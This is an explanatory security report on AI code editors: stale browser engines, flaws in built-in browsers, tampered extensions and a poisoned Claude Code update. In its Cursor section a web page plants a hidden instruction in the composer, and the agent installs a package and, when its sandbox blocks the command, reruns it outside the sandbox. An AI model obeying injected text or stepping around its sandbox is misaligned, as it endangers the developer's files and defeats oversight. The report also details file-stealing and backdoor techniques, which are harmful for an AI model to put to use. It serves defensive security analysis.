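The remaining CVEs also vary in how useful they are to an attacker. Some work only on Windows. Several on OX's list are in DevTools, the panel web developers use to inspect a page, which an attacker might be unable to reach in an editor. Others can only crash the renderer, or are useful only to someone who already controls it. OX called the one flaw it tested "1% of the attack surface", but that figure is one flaw out of the 94 known, and a count of flaws doesn't measure the attack surface.

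The delay still creates risk, because an attacker needs only one working combination of flaws and can use the published fixes to look for it. An attacker who already has an exploit for an old version of Chrome may find it easier to adapt it to an editor than to discover a new flaw. The count of 94 is a sign of how far maintenance had fallen behind, which is a weaker claim than OX's statement that all 94 were "exploitable".

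### Was a crash worth fixing?

Cursor's first reply to OX was "We consider self-DOS to be out of scope." A denial-of-service (DoS) attack stops a program from working, and Cursor was treating the crash as something users did to themselves. Windsurf had not replied by the time OX published its findings.

OX answered that the crash came from corrupted memory, which an attacker could use to run code, and that Cursor's reply ignored the other 93 CVEs. Cursor was right that OX had demonstrated only a crash, but the objection about the other CVEs is hard to dispute. OX had shown that Cursor lacked a security fix that Chrome's users had received in July, and a vendor can act on that information before anyone builds a complete attack.

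Later that month, an employee posted a fuller response from Cursor's security team in the company's forum thread *Fix your know 94 vulnerabilities you selfish devs*. The team acknowledged that Cursor's Chromium and Electron were out of date and said it expected to ship fixes by the end of October. It had reviewed the relevant CVEs and found no way to attack Cursor without user action. In OX's test, the user had to follow a link, and by default Cursor asks for approval before the agent uses the browser.

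This is an obstacle for an attacker, but browser attacks have always depended on somebody opening a page. Developers routinely open unfamiliar pages, and a page about a programming error would seem normal for an agent to read. A developer asked to approve a visit also can't tell from the address whether the page will exploit V8. If the developer has turned approvals off, the remaining protection depends on the condition of the browser engine and its sandbox.

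The developer who started the thread objected that Cursor, not OX, was responsible for finding out how serious a flaw was. He also pointed out that the promised date gave attackers eight days' notice. That complaint is weaker, since the flaws were already public and customers had asked when to expect a fix. Another user wrote that his employer had banned Cursor because of its response.

It is unclear whether Cursor met its deadline. KomodoSec (2025) found no mention of a browser upgrade in the release notes for version 2.0, which Cursor released on 29 October. Windsurf's October notes did list a newer base. Cursor's users had the upgrade by 25 November, in version 2.1.34. That version used Electron 37.7.0 and Chromium 138.0.7204.251, according to *Are you sure Cursor 2.1 really running VS Code 1.105?*. This Chromium version includes the fix for CVE-2025-7656, so Cursor's users got it at most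 133 days after Chrome's users did.

### The engines in late 2026

A year after OX's test, the delay had shrunk considerably in Windsurf but not in Cursor. Google's editor, Antigravity, had an even older engine as of August, when its version details were last published.

| Editor | Date of the information | VS Code base | Electron | Chromium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin Desktop (formerly Windsurf) | 12 November 2026 | 1.141.2 | 43.8.8 | 150 |
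| Cursor | July 2026; no newer base by mid-October | 1.128 | 40.10.3 | 144 |
| Antigravity IDE | 13 August 2026 | 1.107.0 | 39.2.3 | 142 |
| VS Code | 4 November 2026 | 1.145 | Probably 42 or later | Probably 148 or later |

Windsurf's maker renamed it Devin Desktop in June 2026. According to Devin (2026), the company updated the editor's Electron on 23 October, 8 November and 12 November, each time to include security fixes. The 8 November update also moved the editor to VS Code 1.141.2. Microsoft had released 1.145 four days earlier (Releasebot, *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes*, 2026), so Devin Desktop was again four versions behind. Because VS Code now has weekly releases, that gap was about four weeks, compared with four months in 2025.

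Cursor improved at first. In early 2026 it was using Chromium 142 when the current Chrome was 144, according to a user's question, *What's Cursor's policy on keeping Chromium/Electron versions current?*. By 15 July it had moved only to Chromium 144, according to the version details in *"View License" does not work*. The newest Electron already included Chromium 150, so Cursor was six major versions behind.

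A user in the *Request* thread said that Cursor was still based on VS Code 1.128 on 13 October, and an employee later confirmed there that this had not changed. The user gave the current VS Code version as 1.134, but VS Code was at 1.144 on 28 October, and counting back one release a week gives about 1.141 for 13 October. Cursor's base was therefore roughly three months old. The employee also could not give a date for a newer Electron, so the editor probably still contained Chromium 144.

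Cursor says it continuously backports security fixes, which would make it safer than it appears from these numbers, as backports did in 2025. But Electron normally maintains only its three newest major versions, and version 43 was out by July. Cursor would then have had to backport most new fixes to Electron 40 on its own, and outsiders can't confirm from a version number that it did.

Antigravity's case is more surprising because Google also makes Chromium. Its August version used Electron 39.2.3 and Chromium 142.0.7444.175, according to *Antigravity IDE for Linux*, a thread on Google's developer forum. A bug report in *[BUG] Fatal DI Crash on Clean Install / Update* lists the same numbers for a version from 19 May. Google had not taken even a minor Electron update in those three months, although it may have added its own fixes. Cursor was already using a slightly newer release of Electron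 39 at the start of the year.

VS Code's engine version is less certain. The Cursor employee said in July that Microsoft was moving to Electron 42, which uses Chromium 148, but Microsoft may have moved to a newer version since then.

Comparisons with Chrome's version number have also become harder to interpret. If Google kept to its new schedule, Chrome reached version 157 on 3 November, which put Devin Desktop seven major versions behind. That was one more than Windsurf in OX's comparison, even though Devin Desktop's maker had just updated Electron three times in three weeks. A company deciding whether to allow an editor would learn more from a list of the Chromium fixes in each release. In 2025, a Cursor user similarly suggested that the company publish the age of each known issue and what it planned to do about it.

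## Built-in browsers that trust the pages they show (five products, 2026)

An AI code editor's built-in browser can be unsafe even when its engine is up to date, because the editor's maker decides what pages can do. On 29 October 2026, Forever Security published flaws of this kind in the built-in browsers of Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, VS Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop. In each product, a web page or a local file could do something that an ordinary browser blocks.

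The page that OX Security used to crash Cursor and Windsurf relied on a Chromium bug that Google had already fixed. The companies that built the five products introduced the flaws Forever found. According to Help Net Security, each company had loosened its browser's restrictions so that the AI could preview a local project or read what a tab shows. Updating Chromium doesn't undo those changes. ETSI's *EN 304 617 v0.0.5*, an early draft of a European browser standard, makes a similar distinction. Among its security considerations are how an embedded browser communicates with the program around it and whether the browser's protections remain in place after an engine update.

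The renderer's sandbox offers little protection once a browser rule has been relaxed. If the browser's rules allow a page to access a file, a more privileged process fetches it, so the page can get the file without corrupting memory or escaping the sandbox.

### Three rules and the features that strain them

Forever's researcher Gal Weizman and his colleagues tested whether the products still kept three rules of an ordinary browser:

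- A page cannot run commands on the computer.
- A local file cannot read the user's other files.
- Only the browser writes the address bar.

They named the pattern EMBRACE, short for an embedded browser trusted like a real one.

The rule about local files is related to the same-origin policy, which the University of Washington dates to 1995. The policy prevents one website's pages from reading another site's data, so a user can have an unsafe site open in one tab and a bank account in another. Local files don't come from a website, and browsers now generally treat each one as a separate site.

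This is inconvenient for web developers. Suppose the web shop's front page reads its product list from a data file in the same folder. If the developer opens the page directly from disk in Chrome, the page can't read the file and the list stays blank. Developers usually get around this by running a small web server on their own machine, which gives all the project's files one address. An editor that previews pages without a server has to let them read at least some local files, and its maker has to decide which ones.

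Letting an agent read browser tabs weakens the rule that a web page can't run commands. The page still can't start a program directly, but its text can now reach the shell through the agent.

Both features also make the address bar harder to get right. An editor that shows a preview in its own window must track which page is displayed, and the agent needs the same information to tell its tabs apart. The browser engine has the true address, but a maker may find it easier to have the page report its own, and a malicious page can report a false one.

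Browsers with agents have similar problems even when they aren't part of a code editor. Homeland Security Newswire's *Some Agentic AI Browsers Come with Major Cybersecurity Risks* describes a University of Washington study of seven such browsers, four of which created ways around the same-origin policy. The researchers successfully attacked ChatGPT Atlas, using one website to steal information from another embedded in it. They found the conditions for similar attacks in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet. Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer.

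Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise attributes attacks on these browsers to poor isolation. The attacks resemble ones that web developers spent years learning to prevent. In an AI code editor, the same weakness can expose the developer's files and shell as well as other websites.

### What Forever found in each product

Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, and Spcnet.it's *EMBRACE* (2026) give the dates on which Forever reported the flaws and the vendors responded:

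| Product | Rule that failed | What the developer had to do | Reliability | Response by the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | A local file cannot read other files | Click a link to a page in the project | Needs no model after the click | No reply to the report of 27 July; no fix |
| VS Code | A local file cannot read other files | Click a link to a page in the project | Needs no model after the click | Microsoft declined the report of 10 September; no fix |
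| Claude Desktop | A local file cannot read other files | Click a link to a page in the project | Needs no model after the click | Anthropic declined Forever's report of 23 July but accepted another firm's a day later; fix unconfirmed |
| Cursor | A page cannot run commands | Visit a page and press Enter once | Depends on the model; sometimes fails | Fixed on 1 October, after a report of 10 September |
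| GitHub Copilot | Only the browser writes the address bar | Believe the address and enter a password | Depends on whether the person is deceived | Fixed on 13 October in version 1.1.29 |

Forever sells software that monitors AI agents on company computers, so it benefits when customers worry about them. Cornelißen calls the report partly an advertisement but considers its technical details well documented. The vendors' actions support several of the findings. GitHub fixed the Copilot flaw before Forever reported it, Cursor changed its browser, and Anthropic accepted a report from Noma Security of the same problem.

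### Local pages that could read the rest of the disk

Forever's file-reading attack begins with a project that looks like a dull financial report. The developer asks the assistant to set it up according to the README, and the assistant replies with a link to an HTML file in the project. When the developer clicks the link, the page opens in the built-in browser and its script starts reading files without any visible sign.

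The link is more convincing than the same link in an email from a stranger because it comes from the assistant. A developer who has just asked for help setting up a project would also expect to click something.

Codex had no folder restriction, so a local page could request any file. VS Code and Claude Desktop tried to limit each local page to its project folder, which would let the web shop's page read its product list but not the developer's SSH keys. However, both checked only the requests made by the page itself. A page can also start a web worker, a script that runs in the background. The worker's requests weren't checked, so it could read files anywhere on the disk.

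Microsoft and Anthropic had therefore relaxed the rule on purpose, but they made a mistake in limiting the exception, which left the hole. Cursor had left a similar gap when it protected its settings files one by one. A browser can request a file in several ways, and a maker that replaces the browser's rule with its own has to cover all of them.

A page that can read any file still needs each file's path. Forever mapped the disk one folder at a time using the hidden index files that macOS creates in folders a user has opened in Finder. On its own test machine, the attack collected the keys and tokens described earlier, private documents, and the `hosts` file, which can contain the names of a company's internal servers. Spcnet.it adds that a real attacker could take cloud credentials and the files in which browsers store login sessions, but Forever didn't test this. The index files exist only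 on macOS, so an attacker would need another way to find files on Windows or Linux, though this would be easier because many valuable files have standard names and locations.

The attack can read files but can't change them or start a program, although stolen keys may let the attacker do both on other systems. Once the developer clicks the link, the attack is more reliable than a prompt injection because no model is involved. The steps before the click are less certain, since the assistant has to offer the link and the developer has to use it, and none of these accounts covers how often that happens.

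Microsoft and Anthropic declined Forever's reports by citing Workspace Trust, much as Cursor had for malicious projects. Their position is partly reasonable, since a trusted project can usually run programs that read the same files. But both products limited local pages to the project folder even in trusted projects. The companies evidently intended this limit, and the worker bypassed it. The flaw matters most to developers who trust a project so that they can use the agent but don't intend to run the project's code.

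Anthropic rejected Forever's report but accepted the equivalent one that Noma filed a day later, which suggests that the outcome depended on who reviewed each report or how its author presented it. Neither Anthropic nor Forever has said whether a released version of Claude Desktop contains a fix.

On 30 October, Cornelißen found no matching fix in the newest release notes for VS Code (1.144.0, released 28 October) or Codex (0.166.0, released 29 October). Release notes sometimes leave out security fixes, so this is good but not conclusive evidence that both products were still vulnerable. OpenAI had had the report for three months by then. VS Code 1.145 has since come out, and users of either product should check newer versions for a fix.

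Weizman advises companies to list the projects their developers have trusted in Codex and VS Code and to search those projects' HTML files for the pattern his firm published. The search would find copies of the published attack but might miss a page written differently. Cornelißen suggests keeping unfamiliar local pages out of the built-in browser, which is simpler and doesn't depend on recognising the attack. An ordinary browser restricts such pages much more tightly.

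### A web page that reached Cursor's agent

Cursor's browser let every web page put content directly into the composer, the box where the developer writes to the agent. This could be useful when, for example, a developer wants to point to a button on a page and ask the agent to move it, but Cursor also allowed it for pages written by strangers.

Forever's test page showed a harmless-looking button labelled "Start setup", with an instruction for the agent hidden behind it. The agent turned the instruction into a command that installed a package from npm, and the package's installation script opened Calculator. The developer only had to press Enter once to approve. When Cursor's agent sandbox blocked the command, the agent ran it again outside the sandbox, although the page had not told it to.

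In an ordinary prompt injection, the agent comes across the planted text while working on a task. Here the page started the exchange, so a developer could be attacked just by browsing, without giving the agent a task. The text also arrived where the developer's own requests normally appear. A model trained to resist instructions in web pages may be less likely to resist them there, so good results in browser tests may not predict how well it handles this attack.

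The attack sometimes failed, and its success depended on the model. The published accounts give no success rate, so it can't be compared with the rates from the injection studies. The test still shows that a web page could reach Cursor's agent and, through it, the shell.

Cursor fixed the flaw three weeks after Forever reported it, a much faster response than Mindgard received. Cursor did not reply to Forever, publish an advisory or say which version contained the fix. As with the worktree flaw, it did not tell users of older versions that they needed to update.

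### A false address in Copilot

A page in Copilot's browser preview could report its own address to the app. The app checked that the text looked like a web address but did not compare it with the address of the page it had loaded. Forever's page used this to display `github.com/login` above a fake sign-in form.

Checking the address bar doesn't expose a fake sign-in page if the page also controls the address shown there. People usually learn to check the address bar because the page controls everything below it. The false address was unusually believable here because a developer using a GitHub product has good reason to expect a GitHub sign-in page.

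Copilot's agent received the same false address in its list of open tabs, so it could have given a wrong answer to a developer who asked where the form came from. An approval rule based on a site's address would have the same weakness if it relied on the address the page reported. Forever's published findings cover the address bar and the tab list, and do not show that any such rule failed.

This flaw did less direct damage than the others because the page could not read files or run commands, so the attacker obtained only what the developer typed. According to Spcnet.it, the flaw was confirmed in version 1.1.27 on 26 September, and GitHub released its fix 17 days later. Comparing the reported address with the real one is a simple repair because the browser engine already tracks which page it has loaded. Restricting local pages to a project folder is harder because the browser has to enforce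 the limit on every kind of request.

### When a program changes the browser itself

In Forever's attacks, a page reached something outside the browser. An attacker who already has a program on the developer's computer can work in the opposite direction and change what the browser displays. Munis demonstrated this with a malicious MCP server in *MCP Hijacking of Cursor's New Browser* (November 2025). Munis works for Knostic, which sells protection for coding agents and notified Cursor before publishing.

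The developer first had to install and enable the MCP server. The server then altered the code of Cursor's browser feature, and after the next restart, every tab the browser opened also ran the attacker's code. In the demonstration, a fake login page replaced the real one and sent the developer's password to a remote server. Checking the address would probably not have helped, because the developer could have opened the correct site and still seen the attacker's form.

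The alteration went unnoticed because Cursor didn't check for changes to the features it had added to the base editor. VS Code checks its main program files using checksums, which are short values calculated from a file's contents. If a file's checksum differs from the one on record, the editor warns the user that the installation is corrupt. Munis found no such check on Cursor's own features, including the browser. As with the search for Git, code that Cursor's developers wrote may have lacked a protection that VS Code has.

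Extending the check to those features would add only limited protection. In *Deep Dive*, another Knostic demonstration, Goldberg altered a file that the check does cover, adding a harmless label to the list of extensions. The record of correct checksums is stored in the same installation, so a program that can change the file can usually change the record too. The check is therefore good at detecting accidental damage and careless changes, but not tampering by a determined attacker.

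A digital signature would be harder to forge, because the editor's maker keeps the key needed to create it. But if the editor verifies its own signature, an attacker who can rewrite the editor can remove that check. The operating system would have to verify the signature instead, or prevent the developer's ordinary account from changing the editor's files. Blocking those changes makes updates less convenient, because they need an administrator's permission or a separate update service.

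### Does a malicious program need the trick?

An obvious objection to Knostic's demonstration is that the attacker already controlled an MCP server on the developer's machine. Such a server can usually steal files or start other programs without touching the browser, and Munis acknowledges that it could do anything the user could.

Browser makers generally reason the same way. Island's *The Chromium Security Paradox* (2025) notes that Chromium's threat model leaves out attacks by malware already running on the victim's machine. *User Profiles* (2025) found that any application able to write to a user's home folder could install code in an ordinary browser, send its traffic through an attacker's websites or change which devices a site may use. Browsers check the integrity of some of these settings, such as those for extensions, but not others. Cursor's missing check is therefore less unusual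 than Knostic's account suggests.

The objection is largely right about how much power the attacker gains, but changing the browser still gives the attacker some advantages. The altered browser can capture a password that the developer types but never stores on the disk. The altered code may also remain after the developer removes the malicious MCP server, because deleting the server's settings doesn't restore the file it changed. The developer could then wrongly think the problem was over.

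The trick is more useful to an attacker who can write files but can't yet run a program. If the editor loads an altered file at its next start, the attacker's code runs as part of the editor. A hijacked agent might be in that position if it could edit files outside the project but needed approval to run commands. Goldberg says malicious prompts and rules files could cause the same kind of change, although his demonstration used an extension.

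The flaws that Forever found should still be fixed, because the author of a web page or an HTML file normally has no authority on the developer's computer, and the built-in browser is supposed to enforce that limit.

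## A tampered extension sent as an update, and what any extension can reach (Cursor, 2026)

An installed extension faces almost no limits like the one that the pages in Forever's tests had to get around. On 29 October 2026, the day Forever published its findings, an attacker took advantage of this to try to break into Cursor users' computers. For about 11 hours, Cursor's marketplace, where the editor downloads extensions, supplied altered copies of Claude Code, the extension that adds Anthropic's coding agent to an editor. At most 5,000 people received one, according to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November.

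The attacker used a series of stolen keys and passwords to get from one of Cursor's suppliers to the marketplace, and didn't need a prompt injection, a malicious project or an outdated browser engine.

### From a supplier's key to the marketplace

The supplier was Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies. Cursor shared data with Fireworks through an online storage area and had given it a read-only key to the files there. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy files.

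The files contained traces, which are records of an agent's sessions. Most were from 2025, and all came from sessions without Privacy Mode, a setting that keeps a user's code and prompts out of model training. A trace can include anything the developer typed or the agent read, such as passwords in an `.env` file. Cursor had failed to remove credentials from a small number of traces.

The attacker then got from the traces to the marketplace in three steps:

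1. Credentials in the traces opened some of the online services that Cursor used for its own work.
2. Those services held archived source code, customer-support conversations, contact details and summaries of some agent sessions. They also held credentials that customers had sent to the support team.
3. A credential in this internal data let the attacker write to the marketplace's cache, where Cursor kept copies of extensions ready for download.

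Cursor has not said whose credentials opened its services. They may have come from sessions in which its own employees were using the editor.

It is also unclear when the attacker obtained the key, because Fireworks had two breaches that month. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes the first, which Fireworks detected on 6 October. Someone had used the company's internal credentials to read environment variables, which are settings that often hold passwords and keys. The second began on 23 October at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, according to Inc. Russia. The next day, the attackers entered Fireworks' development systems and ran a program that leaked more customer data.

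Either breach could have exposed Cursor's key, because the first reached a place where companies keep keys and the second reached customers' data. If the first breach exposed the key, the attacker may have had about three weeks to search Cursor's data before altering the extension. If the second did, the whole chain took five days.

Fireworks' warning about the later breach came too late to help Cursor's users. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) reports that Fireworks notified its partners on the evening of 2 November, four days after the altered extension appeared. Notion, which makes note and document software, was also a partner. Notion's stolen chat records mostly had no names attached, but they included everything users had typed, including any passwords.

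Cursor says it detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, then switched off the key and began replacing credentials. It says this happened before the attack on the marketplace but gives no date. If the events happened in that order, the attacker still had a working credential after Cursor had started revoking them. That would be an understandable failure, since Cursor had to search a large amount of stolen text for credentials, and missing even one would have left the attacker with access.

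### What the altered extension did

The attacker used Anthropic's real identifier for the extension (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). The editor therefore treated the altered copy as a version of an extension the developer already trusted. Checking the publisher's name would not have helped. Microsoft said Anthropic had confirmed that its systems were not compromised.

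Phorion, a Mac security company, analysed the altered copy. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), the attacker had added code to the start of the extension's main file, while the rest looked like the genuine extension. The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, without the developer clicking anything or giving the agent a task.

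The altered extension tried to create an SSH backdoor, a hidden way to log in to the computer later. It added the attacker's key to the computer's list of authorised keys and tried to switch on the SSH service, which lets in anyone who holds a key on that list.

It also opened a connection from the developer's computer to the attacker's server, which the attacker could use to connect back. Home and office networks usually block connections that start outside but allow those that start inside. The connection could stay open after the developer closed the editor, and if it failed, the code retried about once a minute. The code also set itself to run again after a restart.

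The backdoor was incomplete on most computers because switching on SSH requires administrator rights, which an extension normally lacks. On Macs, the attacker's code also had a bug. It checked whether SSH was off, got an error because it lacked those rights, and skipped the step that would have switched SSH on.

Cursor's *Security notice* of 29 October said the attempt would fail except in "highly unusual circumstances" where someone had started Cursor with administrator rights. That was too reassuring for developers who already had remote login (SSH) turned on. Phorion's chief executive, Calum Hall, warned that the backdoor would be ready to use if a Mac had remote login on, or as soon as its owner turned it on.

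Other parts of the attack did not need administrator rights. The extension sent the attacker the names of the computer and its user, the user's Git email address, the folders in use and the computer's public IP address. It also sent the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that appeared to hold keys or passwords. The attacker could use these names to decide which computers were worth returning to.

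### How much harm is confirmed

Cursor has confirmed the thefts from its storage area and internal services. The company says the exposed traces covered fewer than 0.05% of users. They contained API credentials for fewer than 0.01% of its customers. An API credential lets a program use an online service on the credential owner's account. These small shares don't measure how useful the data was, since a few credentials were enough to reach the marketplace.

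The harm on developers' computers is less certain. At most 5,000 people requested one of the altered copies and may have received it. The Russian news report *В расширение Claude Code для Cursor внедрили троян для удалённого доступа* (2026) describes this as about 5,000 affected computers, which sounds like a count of infections. It correctly notes that there is no figure for computers on which the attacker gained a working connection. Cursor has not reported the attacker logging in to any customer's computer.

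Cursor's first notice was also incomplete. It named only version 2.1.313 of the extension and said there was no evidence that other versions were affected, but the company later added version 2.1.312. A security team that searched only for 2.1.313 would have missed the altered copies of 2.1.312.

Removing the extension does not remove the backdoor, because the added code leaves separate files that keep running. Cursor published scripts to find and delete these files, and advised affected users to replace any credentials the computer could reach. Cursor also had the attacker's server taken offline, which cut off the existing connections. The takedown does not show what the attacker did through those connections beforehand.

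### Where the attack could have failed

The attack had many steps, and a different safeguard could have stopped each one.

| Step | A safeguard that could have stopped it | Main limit of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker uses Fireworks' key | A key that works only from Fireworks' network | Fails if the attacker is already inside that network |
| The traces contain credentials | Removing credentials before sharing, and deleting old traces | Automatic searches miss some credentials |
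| Those credentials open Cursor's services | Replacing credentials regularly and requiring a second proof of identity | Recent credentials may still work, and some programs can't give a second proof |
| Internal data contains a credential for the cache | Searching stored data for credentials | Has to cover messages and support requests as well as code |
| The attacker puts altered files in the cache | A digital signature that the editor checks before installing an extension | Fails if the attacker can also obtain a valid signature |
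| Editors download the altered copy | Waiting a day before installing updates | Delays security fixes too |
| The extension runs with the developer's authority | Separate permissions for each extension | Many useful extensions need broad permissions |

Cursor has since adopted several of these measures. It restricted its credentials to approved networks where possible, replaced all credentials in use across its internal systems, and extended its searches for exposed secrets. Network restrictions are sensible but might not have stopped the first theft. The attackers in the second Fireworks breach ran their program inside Fireworks' systems, so if they used Cursor's key from there, the request would have come from an approved network.

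Replacing credentials more often looks more promising. Most of the traces dated from 2025, so at least some of the credentials that still worked in October 2026 were probably many months old.

A signature check would have protected users even if every earlier safeguard had failed, because the editor would have refused to install a copy with an invalid signature. The editor accepted the altered copies that the attacker put in the cache, so it either made no such check or made one that did not detect the change. Cursor better protected the editor itself, which it releases from a separate system. The attacker never reached that system or obtained the keys that sign its releases.

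An attacker who takes over a publisher's account may be able to release a properly signed malicious version, which even a good signature check would not catch. In November 2025, a user warned on Cursor's forum, in a post titled *Npm supplychain worm "Shai-Hulud 2.0"*, that a version of a real extension, AsyncAPI Preview, contained malware that searched for secrets and tried to spread through GitHub. The post is one user's warning rather than an investigation, but it describes malware that a check for changes made after publication would miss.

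Waiting a day before installing updates would have worked against the copies in October, which were available for 11 hours and 8 minutes. But waiting only helps if somebody discovers the malware in the meantime. Phorion noticed the attack because the extension was already running on people's computers. If every developer waited a day, attacks might go undiscovered for a day longer, unless marketplaces or security firms ran the new versions first.

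### Why one extension is enough

Phone apps usually need the owner's permission to use the camera or read the contacts. VS Code-type editors set no such limits on individual extensions, so a colour theme that contains code can read the same files as a debugger.

Most of the protections in the earlier cases do not apply to extensions. Approval prompts cover the agent's commands, but an extension can start a program without involving the agent. The agent's sandbox confines those commands but not the extension host. A malicious extension can also ignore Workspace Trust. The altered Claude Code extension could therefore run in a safe project, with the agent idle and every agent command subject to approval.

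Separate permissions would be difficult to add. An extension for a programming language may have to read the whole project, start a compiler and download components. If it needed permission for each, most developers would have to agree or give up the extension, and permission to run programs would alone let it do most of what an attacker wants. Permissions would help more with simple extensions, such as those that change the editor's appearance or count words, because these have no reason to start programs or contact a server.

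Even a rough division of permissions among extensions would make some attacks harder. At present, a word counter has the same access as a compiler tool, so an attacker can put malicious code in whichever kind of extension looks least suspicious. With separate permissions, a word counter update that requested permission to run programs would give the developer a reason to refuse it.

### Keys that any extension could read

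In April 2026, the security firm LayerX published a simpler way for an extension to cause harm. Paz, a researcher at the firm, found that Cursor kept API keys and session tokens in an ordinary database file on the developer's computer. Any extension could read the file. A session token keeps a user signed in, so someone who steals it may be able to use the account without the password. LayerX built a demonstration extension that read the keys and tokens without asking the user anything after installation.

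LayerX itself scored the flaw's severity at 8.2 out of 10, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), which listed the flaw as unresolved on 28 April. The score fits the damage that stolen keys can do, but it exaggerates how much the flaw helps an attacker who already has an extension on the computer, because that attacker can usually read the developer's SSH keys and project passwords too.

Thieves can easily make money from stolen keys for AI models by selling access while the key's owner pays. The security firm Wiz traced two companies whose keys had leaked from one of the AI platforms attacked in autumn 2026. In both cases, someone tested the keys within 30 minutes, Infobae reports. Heavy use of one key began on the fourth day, with about 800,000 calls to Amazon's AI service in 30 hours. The other key had restrictions, yet more than a million calls succeeded within 13 hours. Wiz estimated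 that the two cases together cost over $100,000 at list prices.

Those keys came from a hosting platform rather than an editor, and the two companies may not be typical. But a key stolen from Cursor's database could be used in the same way unless its owner had set a spending limit.

#### Is it the user's responsibility?

Cursor told LayerX that it recognised the issue but that users are responsible for defining their trust boundary. From Paz's account, the company's reasoning appears to be that an extension can reach the file only on a computer where the user has installed it, and that any other program with access to the user's files could read the same data.

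The second point is largely correct, since a malicious game or office program running under the developer's account could read the database too. Protecting this one file would still leave the developer's other credentials exposed to a malicious extension.

LayerX compares Cursor's file with an operating system's keychain, which is a protected store for passwords. Moving the keys there would help but would not fully solve the problem. The usual protection on Windows keeps a secret from the computer's other users, but not from other programs run by the same user. A Mac can distinguish between programs, but an extension runs as part of the editor, so the system may not be able to tell the extension's requests from the editor's. Cursor would also have to stop extensions from getting Cursor's secrets through the editor.

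However, Cursor's reasoning covers only attackers who can already run a program, and some attackers can only read files. The local pages in Forever's tests could read files across the disk in three other products, and Roo Code's search tool could read files outside the project. An agent that follows a planted instruction may also be able to read a file even if it lacks permission to run commands. Someone who copies an unencrypted database can use the keys in it immediately. Encryption would prevent this unless the attacker also had the decryption key.

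The argument about responsibility is weaker still. Users can't set a boundary between an extension and the editor's credentials if the editor gives them no way to do so. They can install fewer extensions, and companies can limit which ones their employees install, but this only reduces the number of extensions that can read everything. Cursor chose where to store the keys, so only Cursor can protect them from an extension the developer has good reason to use.

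The attacker in October wanted lasting remote access, but the plan depended on administrator rights that the extension usually didn't have. Reading Cursor's database required no such rights. Neither Cursor nor Phorion describes the altered extension reading the database, but if Cursor still stored keys the same way by October, an attacker with a simpler plan could have collected them from every computer that ran the extension. The attacker's choices probably limited the damage more than any restriction in the editor did.

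### How common are dangerous extensions?

Two research groups tried to measure the problem in 2024, before most current AI code editors were widely used. In *Developers Are Victims Too*, Edirimannage and colleagues examined 52,880 VS Code extensions and flagged about 6% for suspicious behaviour. Automated checks can recognise code that resembles malware, but legitimate extensions also download files and start programs, so the 6% is better understood as the share that deserved closer inspection than the share made by attackers.

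The other group looked for carelessness rather than malice. In *Protect Your Secrets*, Yue Liu, Tantithamthavorn and Li traced how the code of 27,261 extensions handled passwords and keys. They found that 2,325 (8.5%) exposed credential data, for example by keeping a key in settings that other extensions can read. LayerX later found the same weakness in Cursor itself. The analysis identified possible leaks but did not show that anyone had used them.

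Neither percentage is the chance that a particular developer has a dangerous extension, because both count an extension with ten users the same as one with ten million, and developers don't choose extensions at random. The marketplaces have also changed considerably since 2024. The October attack would hardly affect either percentage, since it involved one extension that had been safe the day before.

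More recent figures come mainly from security firms that follow particular attackers. In September 2025, Koi Security reported 24 malicious extensions that appeared within about a month on Microsoft's marketplace and on Open VSX, the store many forks depend on. Cybernews' *Vibe coders lose crypto after installing extensions on popular marketplaces* (2025) describes an internal plan that Koi recovered from the attackers, which included a script to raise an extension's download count to 50,000 to make it look popular. Counts like Koi's include only the extensions someone has discovered, so they can't show whether the problem is growing or researchers are finding more of it.

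A developer lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a fake extension in Cursor, according to SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft*, a report on research by the security company Kaspersky. The extension was presented as a tool for Solidity, a language for programs that handle cryptocurrency, but it only installed malware. Its listing used the real extension's description and logo.

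The search results made the deception easier. In a search for "solidity", the fake appeared fourth and the real extension eighth, although the real one had 61,000 downloads to the fake's 54,000. Kaspersky thought the fake might have ranked higher because it had been updated more recently. After Open VSX removed the first fake, another appeared under a publisher's name with a capital "I" instead of a lowercase "l". The two letters look identical in Cursor's font, so even a careful developer could have missed the difference. This version also appeared to have two million downloads.

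### Why forks use a different marketplace

VS Code gets extensions from Microsoft's Visual Studio Marketplace. Microsoft's terms allow only its own products to use that store, so Cursor, Windsurf and other forks need another source. Most rely on Open VSX, the Eclipse Foundation's open-source marketplace. Open VSX became the default source for Cursor's marketplace in June 2025.

Cursor keeps its own cached copies of Open VSX extensions, which gives an attacker another place to alter them. This caused confusion on 30 October 2026, when Help Net Security reported that Phorion had found the malicious package on Open VSX. Two weeks later, after investigating, Cursor said that Open VSX had never contained the malware. Cursor's explanation is more convincing because it identifies where the altered files were, and users of its marketplace could easily have assumed that the files came from Open VSX.

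#### Recommended names that nobody owned

VS Code recommends extensions that suit the developer's files or installed software. Koi found that four forks, Cursor, Windsurf, Google's Antigravity and Trae, had copied these recommendations even though some of the extensions did not exist on Open VSX, the marketplace the forks use. Nobody had registered those extensions' publisher names there, so an attacker could have claimed one and uploaded malware under it. The editor would then have recommended the malware to its users.

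Koi claimed some of the names itself and uploaded harmless placeholders. Developers installed one of them more than 500 times, according to Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks*. That is few compared with a popular extension, but these users had little reason to be suspicious because their editor had suggested the placeholder.

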